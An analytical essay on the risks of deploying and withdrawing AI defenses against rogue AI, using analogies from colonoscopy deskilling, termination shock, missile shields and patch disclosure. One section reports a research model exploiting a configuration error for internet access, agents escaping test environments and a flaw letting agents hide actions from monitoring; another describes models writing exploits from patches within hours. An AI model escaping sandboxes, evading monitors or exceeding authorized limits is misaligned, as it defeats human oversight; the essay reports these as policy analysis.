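The best-known evidence that AI can erode human skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

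Before the change, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterward they found one in 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. For example, fewer of the patients in the second period were women. The researchers adjusted for patients' sex and age, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. She also notes that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani points out that the total number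 of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before, 26.7 percent with AI and 27.2 percent afterward. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent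 with AI, but showed no clear gain or loss once it was gone. Some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A temporary loss would be reassuring for hospitals, but less so for a defense, because an attacker could strike in the first week after people withdrew it. Regular practice may also not be enough to preserve skills. The Polish doctors did almost half of their examinations without AI after the change, so if they lost skill, that much practice didn't prevent it.

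Neither study can show what happens over a decade, as the people who knew the old methods retire. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and nobody teaches their replacements the old methods, about 35 percent of the original experts will remain after ten years and 12 percent after twenty. Some AI defenses will also do work that no human ever did, so withdrawing one would mean falling back on older machines, if anyone had kept them running.

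### Emergency powers outlast the emergency

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that much of the growth of American government happened in crises, such as the two world wars and the Great Depression. The government took on new powers in each crisis and gave up some of them afterward, but it stayed larger than it would have been without the crisis. By then officials and the groups that benefited had reasons to defend the new arrangements, courts had approved them, and the public had got used to them. For example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control dealings with wartime enemies. In 1933, with the country at peace, President Franklin Roosevelt cited the act when he closed every bank in the United States.

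Governments also grow without such crises. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest public sectors in the world, so rising incomes and demand for public services may explain much of the growth that Higgs attributed to emergencies. Governments do give up some emergency powers. The United States ended most rationing and price controls within about two years of the Second World War, and cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to under 2 million in 1947.

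Higgs cared more about the scope of a government's powers than about its spending, so Sweden's budget doesn't refute him. But the American demobilization shows that a government can dismantle even an enormous emergency program when voters want it gone and can see that the emergency is over.

Voters might not be able to tell when the threat from rogue AI has ended, since there will be no formal surrender. The agency that runs Drexler's permanent surveillance would probably have the best information about the remaining danger, but its staff would lose their jobs if they reported that the danger had passed. The agency could cite continued attacks as evidence that people still needed it, or an end to attacks as evidence that the surveillance was working. An expiry date would at least force somebody to make the case for renewal.

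### The threat grows behind the shield

A defense can also become more dangerous to remove as the threat it holds back grows. Climate researchers have studied this problem in solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles would mask the warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases. If people kept emitting for decades and then suddenly stopped spraying, the Earth would start warming at once, and much of the masked warming would arrive within years instead of decades. Researchers call this rapid warming termination shock.

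*The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) argues that termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if the spraying stopped, is much less likely than people usually assume. It would happen only if the spraying was masking a lot of warming, stopped suddenly, and could not be restarted for many months. If the spraying masked only a few tenths of a degree, people could stop at any time without causing the shock. They could also phase out a larger program slowly, although keeping the extra warming to 0.2°C per decade would take 50 years for each degree masked.

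If an accident or attack stopped the program, people would have time to restart it. About 92 percent of the particles would still be in the air after a month and roughly half after eight months, and the oceans would take even longer to warm. According to SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?*, the danger arises if nobody restarts a large program within a year or two. Parker and Irvine therefore recommend that several countries keep spare equipment. They assume that a very large program would cost about $50 billion to set up and $12.5 billion a year to run, which many countries could afford.

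If several countries could do the spraying, no single country could force the world to stop. Parker and Irvine see both a benefit and a drawback in this, because a country harmed by the spraying might be unable to end it.

Nobody has ever caused a termination shock, but American foresters have seen something similar. From 1935, the US Forest Service tried to control every fire by ten o'clock the next morning. In many dry forests, small fires no longer cleared away dead wood and young trees, so there was more to burn when a fire escaped control.

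A defense against rogue AI could likewise stop attacks while the ability to attack kept growing, so withdrawing it would leave people in more danger than they were in before they installed it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe without the defense is 1 percent per year when people install it, and doubles every two years as AI improves. After ten years, that chance is 32 percent per year. A three-month gap in the defense would then carry a risk of about 9 percent, compared with about 0.25 percent at the beginning.

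In other ways, a defense against attackers is harder to withdraw than solar geoengineering. Attackers can wait for the day a defense goes offline, a danger that has no equivalent with greenhouse gases. The sprayed particles also keep working for months after the last flight, while a service that watches data centers stops protecting people as soon as it is turned off. Parker and Irvine recommend spare equipment mainly for cases where people want the program to continue, so it would help less here. An identical backup can replace a defense that an attacker has destroyed, but if people want to withdraw a defense because of a fault, they need a backup with a different design that doesn't share it.

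The comparison with geoengineering may be unfair to AI defenses in one respect. Geoengineering does nothing to reduce greenhouse gases, but a strong defense might discourage people from preparing attacks. Drexler hopes that defenses will be strong enough to make attack pointless. But companies will keep improving AI for commercial reasons, and some of those improvements will help attackers. Nobody has run a defense against rogue AI for long enough to learn which effect is stronger.

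### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and several colleagues develop his worry that people might approve every step and still end up powerless. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to run them. For example, a government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If AI does most of the work, the government has less reason to do so, even if the voting rules stay the same. People would also struggle to fix the economy through politics, because whoever gained economic power could use it to influence politics.

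This can happen without a hostile AI or a single breakthrough. Kulveit and his colleagues think the loss of influence could become an existential catastrophe, and that preventing it would take international coordination, regulation and much new research. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes from the same scenario that, because many AI systems cause the harm together, much of the prevention has to happen in how society uses AI and provides for people who lose their work, rather than inside any one system.

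Withdrawing a defense takes power as well as technical means. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police officers, who could refuse an order. An automated defense might give rulers the same force without that check. The public might have a strong say in approving the first services but much less in removing them twenty years later.

One reply is that people with trustworthy AI advisers would see the danger coming and could ask how to avoid it. A warning would help, but it is not always enough. A company that refuses to automate can lose its customers to one that does, even if the owners of both would prefer that neither did. Another reply is that people can keep their influence without working, as pensioners do now. They could live on investments or public payments, and still vote. But today's pensioners live in countries that depend on other people's work, so they don't show what would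 happen in a country that needed almost no workers.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a related one, points out that such accounts assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted. A war or a public backlash could interrupt it, and might give people a chance to take back some control. The scenario is a forecast that so far rests more on plausible incentives than on measured losses. It is also not a reason to prefer a decisive act, because even after such an act removed the danger from rogue AI, people could still hand over their work and institutions to well-behaved AI one step at a time.

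### Halting a model that nobody depends on

Several events in 2026 suggest that AI companies can stop when they need to. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some of these flaws let the agents reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on October 1.

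METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified this.

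Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. Anthropic announced in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

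These decisions are evidence that a company can stop despite competition. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its stock market debut, when one might have expected investors to object. But the pauses of known length lasted only days or weeks, and Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay are much weaker evidence about withdrawing a defense. No hospital or government had built anything on a model that OpenAI had not released or that Anthropic had not started to train. Anthropic's existing models stayed available throughout (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). OpenAI also paused internal use of its most capable models, so its staff worked without them for 11 days, but they knew the models would probably come back.

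A closer case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9 and withdrew worldwide three days later. The US government had ordered it to cut off foreign nationals over cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, according to Happy Mag's *Anthropic's most powerful AI is back after an 18-day shutdown*, so it shut the model down for everyone. Schenck (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*, reports that it was available again worldwide on July 1. This shows that a company can withdraw a released model quickly when a government insists. But customers had used it for only three days, so they had little time to build on it or forget how they worked before.

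A system can become harder to withdraw the longer people use it, even when little is at stake. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from its chatbot. Many users objected even though they had a newer model to use instead, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. A government that withdrew a defense might have no replacement ready, and would probably face much stronger demands to restore it.

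## What missile defense showed about partial shields

While a defense is still incomplete, it may frighten rival governments into building more weapons, or even into attacking before it can stop their weapons. Strategists have argued since the 1960s about whether a missile defense that stops only some nuclear warheads would make war less likely or more likely.

### Why retaliation discourages attack

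A country can discourage a nuclear attack by making sure it could always strike back. Robert McNamara, then the US secretary of defense, explained this policy in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967). He defined "assured destruction" as the ability to do unacceptable damage to any attacker, even after absorbing a surprise attack. A country has a "first-strike capability" if it can destroy enough of its victim's weapons to prevent retaliation. McNamara said the Soviet Union had no such capability and could not get one in the foreseeable future. The United States kept its land-based missiles underground and most of its missile submarines hidden at sea. Just 400 of its warheads could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

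First-strike stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first. It doesn't require trust. If each government knows that an attack would bring a devastating reply, even a government that expects war has little reason to start it now. TIME's *Upsetting a Delicate Balance* called this way of thinking perverse and paradoxical because it treats offense as good and defense as bad.

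### How a partial shield helps the attacker

Imagine two countries with 1,000 warheads each. A surprise attack would destroy most of the victim's weapons and leave it 200 to reply with. Each country also has a shield that can stop 150 warheads. If one country attacks with everything it has, 850 warheads get through. The victim fires its remaining 200, the attacker's shield stops 150, and only 50 get through.

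Each shield stops 150 warheads, which is a small part of a full attack but most of the victim's weakened retaliation. The shields therefore protect whoever attacks first much better than they protect the victim.

The damage is even more lopsided than the numbers of warheads, because the first ones to arrive destroy the most valuable targets. Suppose, loosely following McNamara's estimate, that 400 warheads destroy half of a country's industry and that every further 400 destroy half of what is left. The advantage of attacking first then depends on the shields as follows:

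| Warheads each shield can stop | Industry a country loses if it attacks first | Industry it loses if the other attacks first | Advantage of attacking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 82% | 53 points |
| 150 | 8% | 77% | 69 points |
| 200 | 0% | 75% | 75 points |
| 500 | 0% | 58% | 58 points |
| 900 | 0% | 16% | 16 points |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | None |

The advantage of striking first is greatest when a shield can stop exactly as many warheads as the victim would have left. Improving the shield up to that point mostly helps the attacker. Further improvements help only the victim, and a shield that can stop all 1,000 warheads removes that advantage.

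Even a government that doesn't want a war may attack if it thinks the other side is about to. Without shields, it would lose 29 percent of its industry by attacking first. If it waited, it would lose 82 percent if the other side attacked and nothing otherwise. A government that cared only about its own industry would therefore attack once it put the chance of an enemy attack above 36 percent. With shields that stop 150 warheads, that threshold falls to 11 percent. Each government knows the other is making the same calculation, so each has more reason to fear the other.

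This argument confuses people because the two countries have equal shields. Either country can strike first, though, and going first is much better than going second. In *Star Wars*, a 1986 panel discussion, John Pike argued that leaky defenses on both sides would favor the one that struck first. Lionel Abel, another participant, couldn't see why there would be any inequality unless one side had a better shield.

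If only one country has a shield, its threshold falls to 11 percent and the other's stays at 36 percent. The unshielded country is still less safe, because its rival now has less to fear from retaliation.

The example assumes that governments know how well the shields work. Supporters of partial defenses answer that an attacker would not know. It couldn't predict which of its warheads would get through, so it couldn't count on destroying the victim's missiles. It would also be relying on a shield of its own that had never been used in battle. This is reasonable, but a frightened government may act on its rival's claims about a shield rather than on a cautious estimate.

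The effect also depends on what the shield protects. If the victim used its shield to defend missile bases instead of cities, and this saved 150 more of its warheads, it could retaliate with 350 instead of 200. A partial shield over missile bases therefore makes a first strike less attractive.

### The first debate and the 1972 treaty

McNamara's main objection to a large shield was that the Soviet Union would respond. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's press release of 18 September 1967, he expected the Soviets to answer a heavy anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system across the United States by building enough new weapons to cancel it out. In a secret meeting, he had predicted two decades of escalation that would cost each side $30–40 billion and leave neither better off.

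Suppose only one country builds a shield that stops 150 warheads, and the other still wants to be able to land 200 in retaliation. If the other country can hide new warheads on submarines, it needs 150 more. If it can only add missiles of the old kind, of which one in five survives an attack, it needs 750 more. In that case, the country with the shield would face a first strike of 1,750 warheads, and 1,600 would get through, compared with 1,000 before it built the shield.

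McNamara also had evidence that offense was cheaper than defense. A few years earlier, the Air Force general Glenn Kent had studied for most of a year every way to limit the damage from a Soviet attack, including interceptors and fallout shelters. He found that whatever the United States spent on these defenses, the Soviets could overwhelm them with a larger attack for less money, according to his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*.

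The United States was itself reacting to Soviet defenses. In a draft memorandum to President Johnson, McNamara reported that the Soviets had begun building an ABM system around Moscow and another system elsewhere that might also stop missiles. The second system turned out to be a defense against aircraft, but American officials had already used it to help justify putting several warheads on each missile.

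The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, did not see why defenses should be a problem. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes him as bemused when McNamara explained the argument against them at a summit in June 1967. By McNamara's later account, Kosygin answered that defense was moral and offense was immoral.

McNamara warned against a heavy missile defense system, but in the same speech he announced that the United States would build a "thin" one against a possible Chinese attack. TIME's *Defense* reported that critics attacked the plan both for doing far too little and for doing far too much.

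Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, was among those who wanted a larger defense. In *For the ABM* (1969), he argued that both superpowers should build massive defenses instead of adding offensive weapons. The Atlas Society's *The Moral Necessity of Missile Defense* quotes his best-known line: "We should prefer live Americans to dead Russians." By 1969 President Nixon had replaced the thin shield with Safeguard, which would mainly protect missile bases. Brennan supported Safeguard but thought it too small, and he objected to protecting the missiles that held other people hostage instead of protecting the people.

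Brennan expected the Soviets to agree because they had long cared more about defense than offense. If both countries moved their money from offense to defense, they could reach the bottom row of the table. But neither could safely do so while the other might spend its money on warheads instead, particularly if warheads were cheaper than interceptors.

The two governments chose instead to limit defenses through the ABM Treaty of 1972, which barred each from defending its whole territory. Each could defend its capital and one missile field, with at most 100 interceptors at each, and in 1974 they reduced this to one site per country. The United States opened its site in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it within months. Governments rarely withdraw a working defense, but the treaty had kept this one so small that few people relied on it.

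In the decade after the treaty ruled out large shields, both countries added thousands of strategic warheads, although McNamara's theory alone would have predicted a slower arms race. Governments evidently had other reasons to build weapons, so it is hard to tell how much any one shield contributes to an arms race.

### Changing from offense to defense

In March 1983 President Reagan announced research on a shield that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Critics called his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) "Star Wars". TIME reported that the Soviets saw the speech as a threat to neutralize their ability to retaliate, and that losing this ability would make their country a tempting target.

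Charles Glaser, a political scientist, argued in *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984) that the world might not be safer even if the shields worked. Each country would keep looking for ways through the other's shield, and a small advance would matter far more than it does when both countries are vulnerable. Suppose each country in the example can stop 1,000 warheads, and one of them secretly builds 1,100. It could then land 100 without suffering any reply. Glaser also thought that countries with less fear of a nuclear reply might be more willing to fight conventional wars.

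Keith Payne and Colin Gray, who favored defenses, concluded in *Nuclear policy and the defensive transition* (1984) that nuclear disarmament was politically feasible only if combined with defenses. Shields would reduce the advantage of cheating. If two countries without shields agreed to destroy all their warheads, one that secretly kept 20 could threaten the other with destruction. If each had a shield that could stop 150 warheads, the hidden 20 would be almost useless.

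But the countries would have to get there safely, and during the transition both offensive and defensive weapons would be effective. Suppose each country in the example keeps a shield that stops 150 warheads while they gradually cut their arsenals. What happens on the way depends mainly on how many of the victim's warheads survive a first strike:

| Warheads on each side | First strike that gets through | Reply that gets through if one in five survive | Reply that gets through if four in five survive |
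|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 850 | 50 | 650 |
| 750 | 600 | 0 | 450 |
| 500 | 350 | 0 | 250 |
| 300 | 150 | 0 | 90 |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one in five warheads survives a first strike, halving both countries' arsenals could make striking first more tempting. A country with 500 warheads could attack without suffering any reply. If four in five survive, for example because most are on submarines, the victim can still retaliate strongly through most of the reductions. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, reached a similar conclusion about arms reductions without defenses. They found that the types of weapons and how they are deployed matter more than the total number, and that cuts can make a first strike more attractive unless countries also make the remaining weapons harder to destroy.

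Kent and David Thaler developed this work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government. Their method, published in 1989, compares what each side can expect if it strikes first with what it can expect if it strikes second. Kent and Thaler (1990) applied it to missile shields in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*. They judged that first-strike stability was robust at the time, but that a nationwide shield on either side would generally weaken it if the shield competed with the other side's offensive weapons.

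They also thought there might be a safe level of defense, strong enough to stop an accidental launch or a smaller country's attack but too weak to undermine a superpower's deterrent. The first phase of the planned American system seemed to exceed that level. If the superpowers tried to switch from offense to defense, both would need effective bombers throughout the transition. Missile shields don't stop bombers, so each country could still retaliate while the shields were incomplete.

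### Nitze's criteria

Paul Nitze, Reagan's chief arms control adviser, proposed three conditions for deploying SDI. The defenses had to be feasible, survivable and cost-effective at the margin (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). In a February 1985 speech, he described a transition in which the superpowers would rely more and more on defenses as they cut their nuclear arms.

A survivable defense is one that an enemy can't easily destroy before attacking. The Los Angeles Times' *Standards for 'Star Wars' Modified* (1985) quotes Nitze's warning that fragile defenses would be "tempting targets for a first strike". A fragile shield is also more useful to the country that strikes first, because it only has to last until the victim retaliates, and the victim may have too few weapons left to destroy it.

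A defense is cost-effective at the margin if adding to it costs less than the extra offensive weapons needed to overcome the addition. If an extra warhead costs $10 million and stopping it costs $15 million, the attacker can cancel $15 billion of new defenses with $10 billion of new warheads, and will be tempted to do so. If stopping it costs only $5 million, the attacker must spend twice as much as the defender and may prefer to negotiate. The total price of the shield matters less than how the other side can respond to the next addition.

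The criteria lasted about two months in their original form. By April 1985 officials were saying the system needed to be only "reasonably" survivable. Fred Iklé, an under secretary of defense, said it should not be decisive if defense cost 10 or even 100 percent more than offense. A State Department official pointed out that the United States was richer than the Soviet Union. Nitze rejected that official's view, but he too had clarified that the system could lose a radar or satellite as long as the rest kept working.

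That clarification was sensible, since no machine is indestructible. Iklé's change was more serious, because if defense costs twice as much as offense, a rival can profit by building more weapons than the defense can handle. Critics had welcomed the original criteria as an almost mathematical test that could stop the program.

Some supporters wanted to deploy partial defenses early. The Heritage Foundation's *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense* argued that early deployments would provide operating experience, discourage dangerous Soviet behavior and help in "building a political constituency for strategic defense". Operating experience could help people find mistakes, but a political constituency would make it harder to withdraw the system if they found one. The Cold War ended before the United States deployed a shield, and the Clinton administration closed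 SDI in 1993.

### After the United States left the treaty

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, saying it needed to defend itself against countries such as North Korea. It installed its first long-range interceptors in Alaska in 2004 and had 44 in Alaska and California by the end of 2017. In tests from 1999 to 2023, interceptors hit their targets 12 times out of 21.

If crews fired four interceptors at each warhead, 44 interceptors would be enough to engage 11 warheads. At the test success rate, at least one of the four would hit about 97 percent of the time if their failures were unrelated. The figure would be lower if one design fault could make all four miss.

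Just before the withdrawal, the political scientist Allan Stam predicted in *False Sense of Security* that the shield would put Americans in more danger because adversaries would react to every step. At first this looked wrong, because Presidents Bush and Putin signed a treaty in May 2002 to cut each country's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, and the New START treaty of 2010 lowered the limit to 1,550. Russia did respond to the withdrawal by abandoning START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never come into force.

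Supporters of limited defenses can say that the predicted instability did not occur. The two largest nuclear powers kept reducing their arsenals, and neither attacked the other. Payne (2021) describes the belief that missile defenses are destabilizing as a Cold War idea with enormous influence on American policy. The National Institute for Public Policy (2022) objects to applying that idea to China because the idea assumes that every leader will be very cautious when both countries are vulnerable. If a leader is not cautious and deterrence fails, a country without a shield has no protection.

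Later evidence is less reassuring. In March 2018 Putin presented a set of new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an intercontinental torpedo, as an answer to American missile defenses. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020, and by 2024 China had more than 600. China has other reasons to build warheads, including its wider rivalry with the United States, so nobody can say how many it built because of the interceptors.

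The quiet years after 2002 mostly show that 44 unreliable interceptors did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. Kent and Thaler had already suggested that a small enough shield might be harmless, so the record is consistent with their view and doesn't show that a larger shield would be safe. Rivals also plan for what a shield might become. *Strategic Defenses* (2019) warns that a limited defense could halt or reverse arms reductions if it even appeared able to nullify a country's deterrent. Because weapons take a long time to develop, someone who judged the withdrawal in 2010 would have seen falling arsenals and a new treaty, eight years before Putin unveiled his response. A mistake in building a defense can take especially long to show when the harm comes from other people's reactions to it.

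### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a much larger shield, now called Golden Dome, meant to protect the United States against missiles from both major and smaller powers. The first stage is more modest. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said in September that this stage would connect existing systems by 2028. They would defend against attacks by "rogue" states and against a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack on the country's leaders. A second stage would add new technology, such as directed-energy weapons, by 2035.

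Protecting leaders long enough to order retaliation could strengthen deterrence, much as protecting missile bases does. But Russia and China have to plan for the second stage too, and Trump's order covers attacks from them. In early November the Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, asked how the two countries might respond, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*.

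The most contentious part of Golden Dome is a planned set of interceptors in orbit. Twelve contractors passed ground tests in summer 2026, the first of four planned milestones. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* reports that flight tests should begin in 2027 and end in 2029 with an attempt to destroy a missile in flight, and that the government could start buying the interceptors in 2030.

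This is a sensible way to find out whether an interceptor works before paying for hundreds. But the tests don't measure what rivals do in the meantime. The program could pass all four milestones while Russia and China prepared to overwhelm the interceptors.

Cost is also still a problem. Guetlein estimates the system will cost about $185 billion through 2035, while the Congressional Budget Office puts a system that fully meets Trump's order at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein says outside estimates misunderstand his design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on it. Guetlein has also told senators that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper weapons can't work in the long run, an argument close to Nitze's about marginal cost.

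Congress had provided about $22.9 billion for Golden Dome by April 2026. The administration wants roughly $17.5 billion more for fiscal 2027, but the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $9.4 billion in a November bill, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The bill was not yet law, and the government was running on temporary funding until December 11. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that work was continuing with money from the previous year. The Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* argues for canceling the program now, because a weapon system is much easier to stop before the government has built it.

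### Rival countries and rogue AI

Missile shields cause trouble mainly because each belongs to one country and weakens another's ability to retaliate. Peace doesn't depend on a rogue AI's ability to retaliate, so a defense that stops half of the AI's attacks doesn't by itself make any government less safe. A country that removes malicious software from its own computers doesn't usually frighten its neighbors, even if it misses some.

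Drexler's impartial security services are meant to work like this. If they really affected only rogue AI, the warhead example would mostly not apply.

Nitze's rule about marginal cost might also matter less. Two superpowers have budgets of similar size, so the one with cheaper weapons can win an arms race. A rogue AI might have far fewer resources than the governments defending against it. If attackers had $1 billion and defenders had $100 billion, the defenders could spend up to 100 times as much to stop each attack as the attackers spent to launch it. Drexler's plan relies on this kind of advantage. The advantage would disappear if a large government protected the rogue AI, or if the AI already controlled much of the economy.

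The argument about missile shields also applies to an AI defense that works against governments as well as rogue AIs. A service that can shut down a rogue AI's data center can probably shut down a rival country's, and surveillance good enough to find hidden computers might help to find hidden missiles. A rival may feel threatened if the service appears able to weaken its deterrent, even if it doesn't believe that anyone plans to use the service this way.

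Sharing the defense might help, but rivals may not believe the offer. Reagan repeatedly offered to share SDI with the Soviet Union. At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, Mikhail Gorbachev said he couldn't take the offer seriously, since the United States would not even share dairy equipment. The ABM Treaty required less trust because each country could count the other's radars and launch sites from space. Drexler's later essays call for defenses that rivals can verify. This would address Gorbachev's doubt, but an AI service is much harder than a radar to inspect by satellite.

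## When half-built AI defenses raise the danger

A defense that stops half of all attacks is usually better than none. But people react to a partial defense, as they do to a missile shield, and their reactions can do more harm than the defense prevents. Attackers can move to whatever is still unprotected, or study a published fix to learn where the flaw was. People who feel protected may take more risks. An adversary that expects to be stopped once the defense is finished may act before then.

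These reactions have to be fairly strong to make a defense worse than nothing. If a defense stops a share s of attacks, the danger rises only if people's reactions multiply the attacks by more than

1 / (1 − s)

For a defense that stops half of attacks to raise the danger, attempted attacks would have to more than double. If it stops 90 percent, they would have to increase more than tenfold. In this count, an attack that does twice as much harm counts as two.

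### Attacks on whatever is left unprotected

Imagine criminals attack one of ten hospitals each month, chosen at random. Nine of the hospitals install an AI service that stops every attack, and the criminals find out. They now attack the tenth hospital every month. Just as many attacks succeed as before, and the total harm rises if the tenth hospital copes worst with attacks, perhaps because it was too poor to buy the service.

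Real criminals would probably give up some attacks, since they had reasons for choosing their earlier targets. But attackers do look for weak spots. According to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, some espionage groups deliberately target routers and similar network equipment, which usually lacks the monitoring software that protects ordinary computers. This finding doesn't show how many of those attacks would otherwise have hit ordinary computers.

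A rogue AI might be harder to discourage than a criminal. If it needs somewhere to run, one unmonitored data center may be enough. Suppose 95 of 100 countries monitor their data centers well. The rogue AI could go to one of the other five, where people might take longer to notice it than in most of the 95. Monitoring data centers may achieve little until nearly every country does it.

### How a fix shows attackers the flaw

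Software companies fix security flaws by publishing patches. An attacker can compare the old version of a program with the new one and work out what the flaw was. Computers that haven't installed the patch are then exposed to attackers who may not have known about the flaw before.

Turning a patch into a working attack used to take skilled people weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI speeds up this work in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. They gave Anthropic's models recent patches and asked them to write working attacks. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, received 18 patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs in web pages. It wrote its first working attack in just under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes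 changes to the source code before it releases the new version, so when the first attack was ready, users would still have had to wait 18 days for the patched browser.

The model also produced eight attacks from 21 Windows patches, without access to the source code, for about $2,000 each. Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of an organization's devices, and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

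Anthropic was testing its own product, and the tests left out some of the difficulties of a real attack. The Firefox attacks worked against one part of the browser running by itself. The Windows attacks gave full control only to someone who could already run programs on the machine. Real attackers also have to find their targets and avoid detection. Even so, the results suggest that patches are becoming useful to attackers within hours.

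Staged releases like the ones CrowdStrike adopted after its 2024 failure let attackers study an update before most machines have received it. A longer wait between stages gives engineers more time to notice a fault in the update, but it also gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw the update fixes.

Keeping a flaw secret isn't safe either, because attackers may find it themselves. Suppose 1,000 computers share a flaw, and attackers have a 20 percent chance of discovering it without help. If the company says nothing, 200 computers are exposed on average. If it publishes a patch, assume that attackers are certain to work out the flaw:

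- If 10 percent of the computers never install the patch, 100 are exposed, so publishing helps.
- If 40 percent never install it, 400 are exposed, so publishing does more harm than silence.

The second case is more likely for medical devices and industrial control systems, which often can't be updated until scheduled maintenance or until the manufacturer allows it. But AI also makes it easier for attackers to find flaws without studying a patch. If their chance of doing so rose from 20 to 60 percent, publishing would be better in both cases.

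Attackers already find many flaws first. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time from a patch to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025. A negative figure means attacks began before the patch existed, so the patch can't have revealed the flaw to the first attackers, though it may still help others copy them.

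The people running AI defenses would face the same choice each time they improved a detector. The update might reveal what the old version missed, and a rogue AI could exploit that at any site that hadn't installed the update.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations early use of Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. This is fairly close to Drexler's idea of using AI to look for weaknesses ahead of the threat, although it covers only software.

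The model found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after one month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company invited about 150 more organizations in June.

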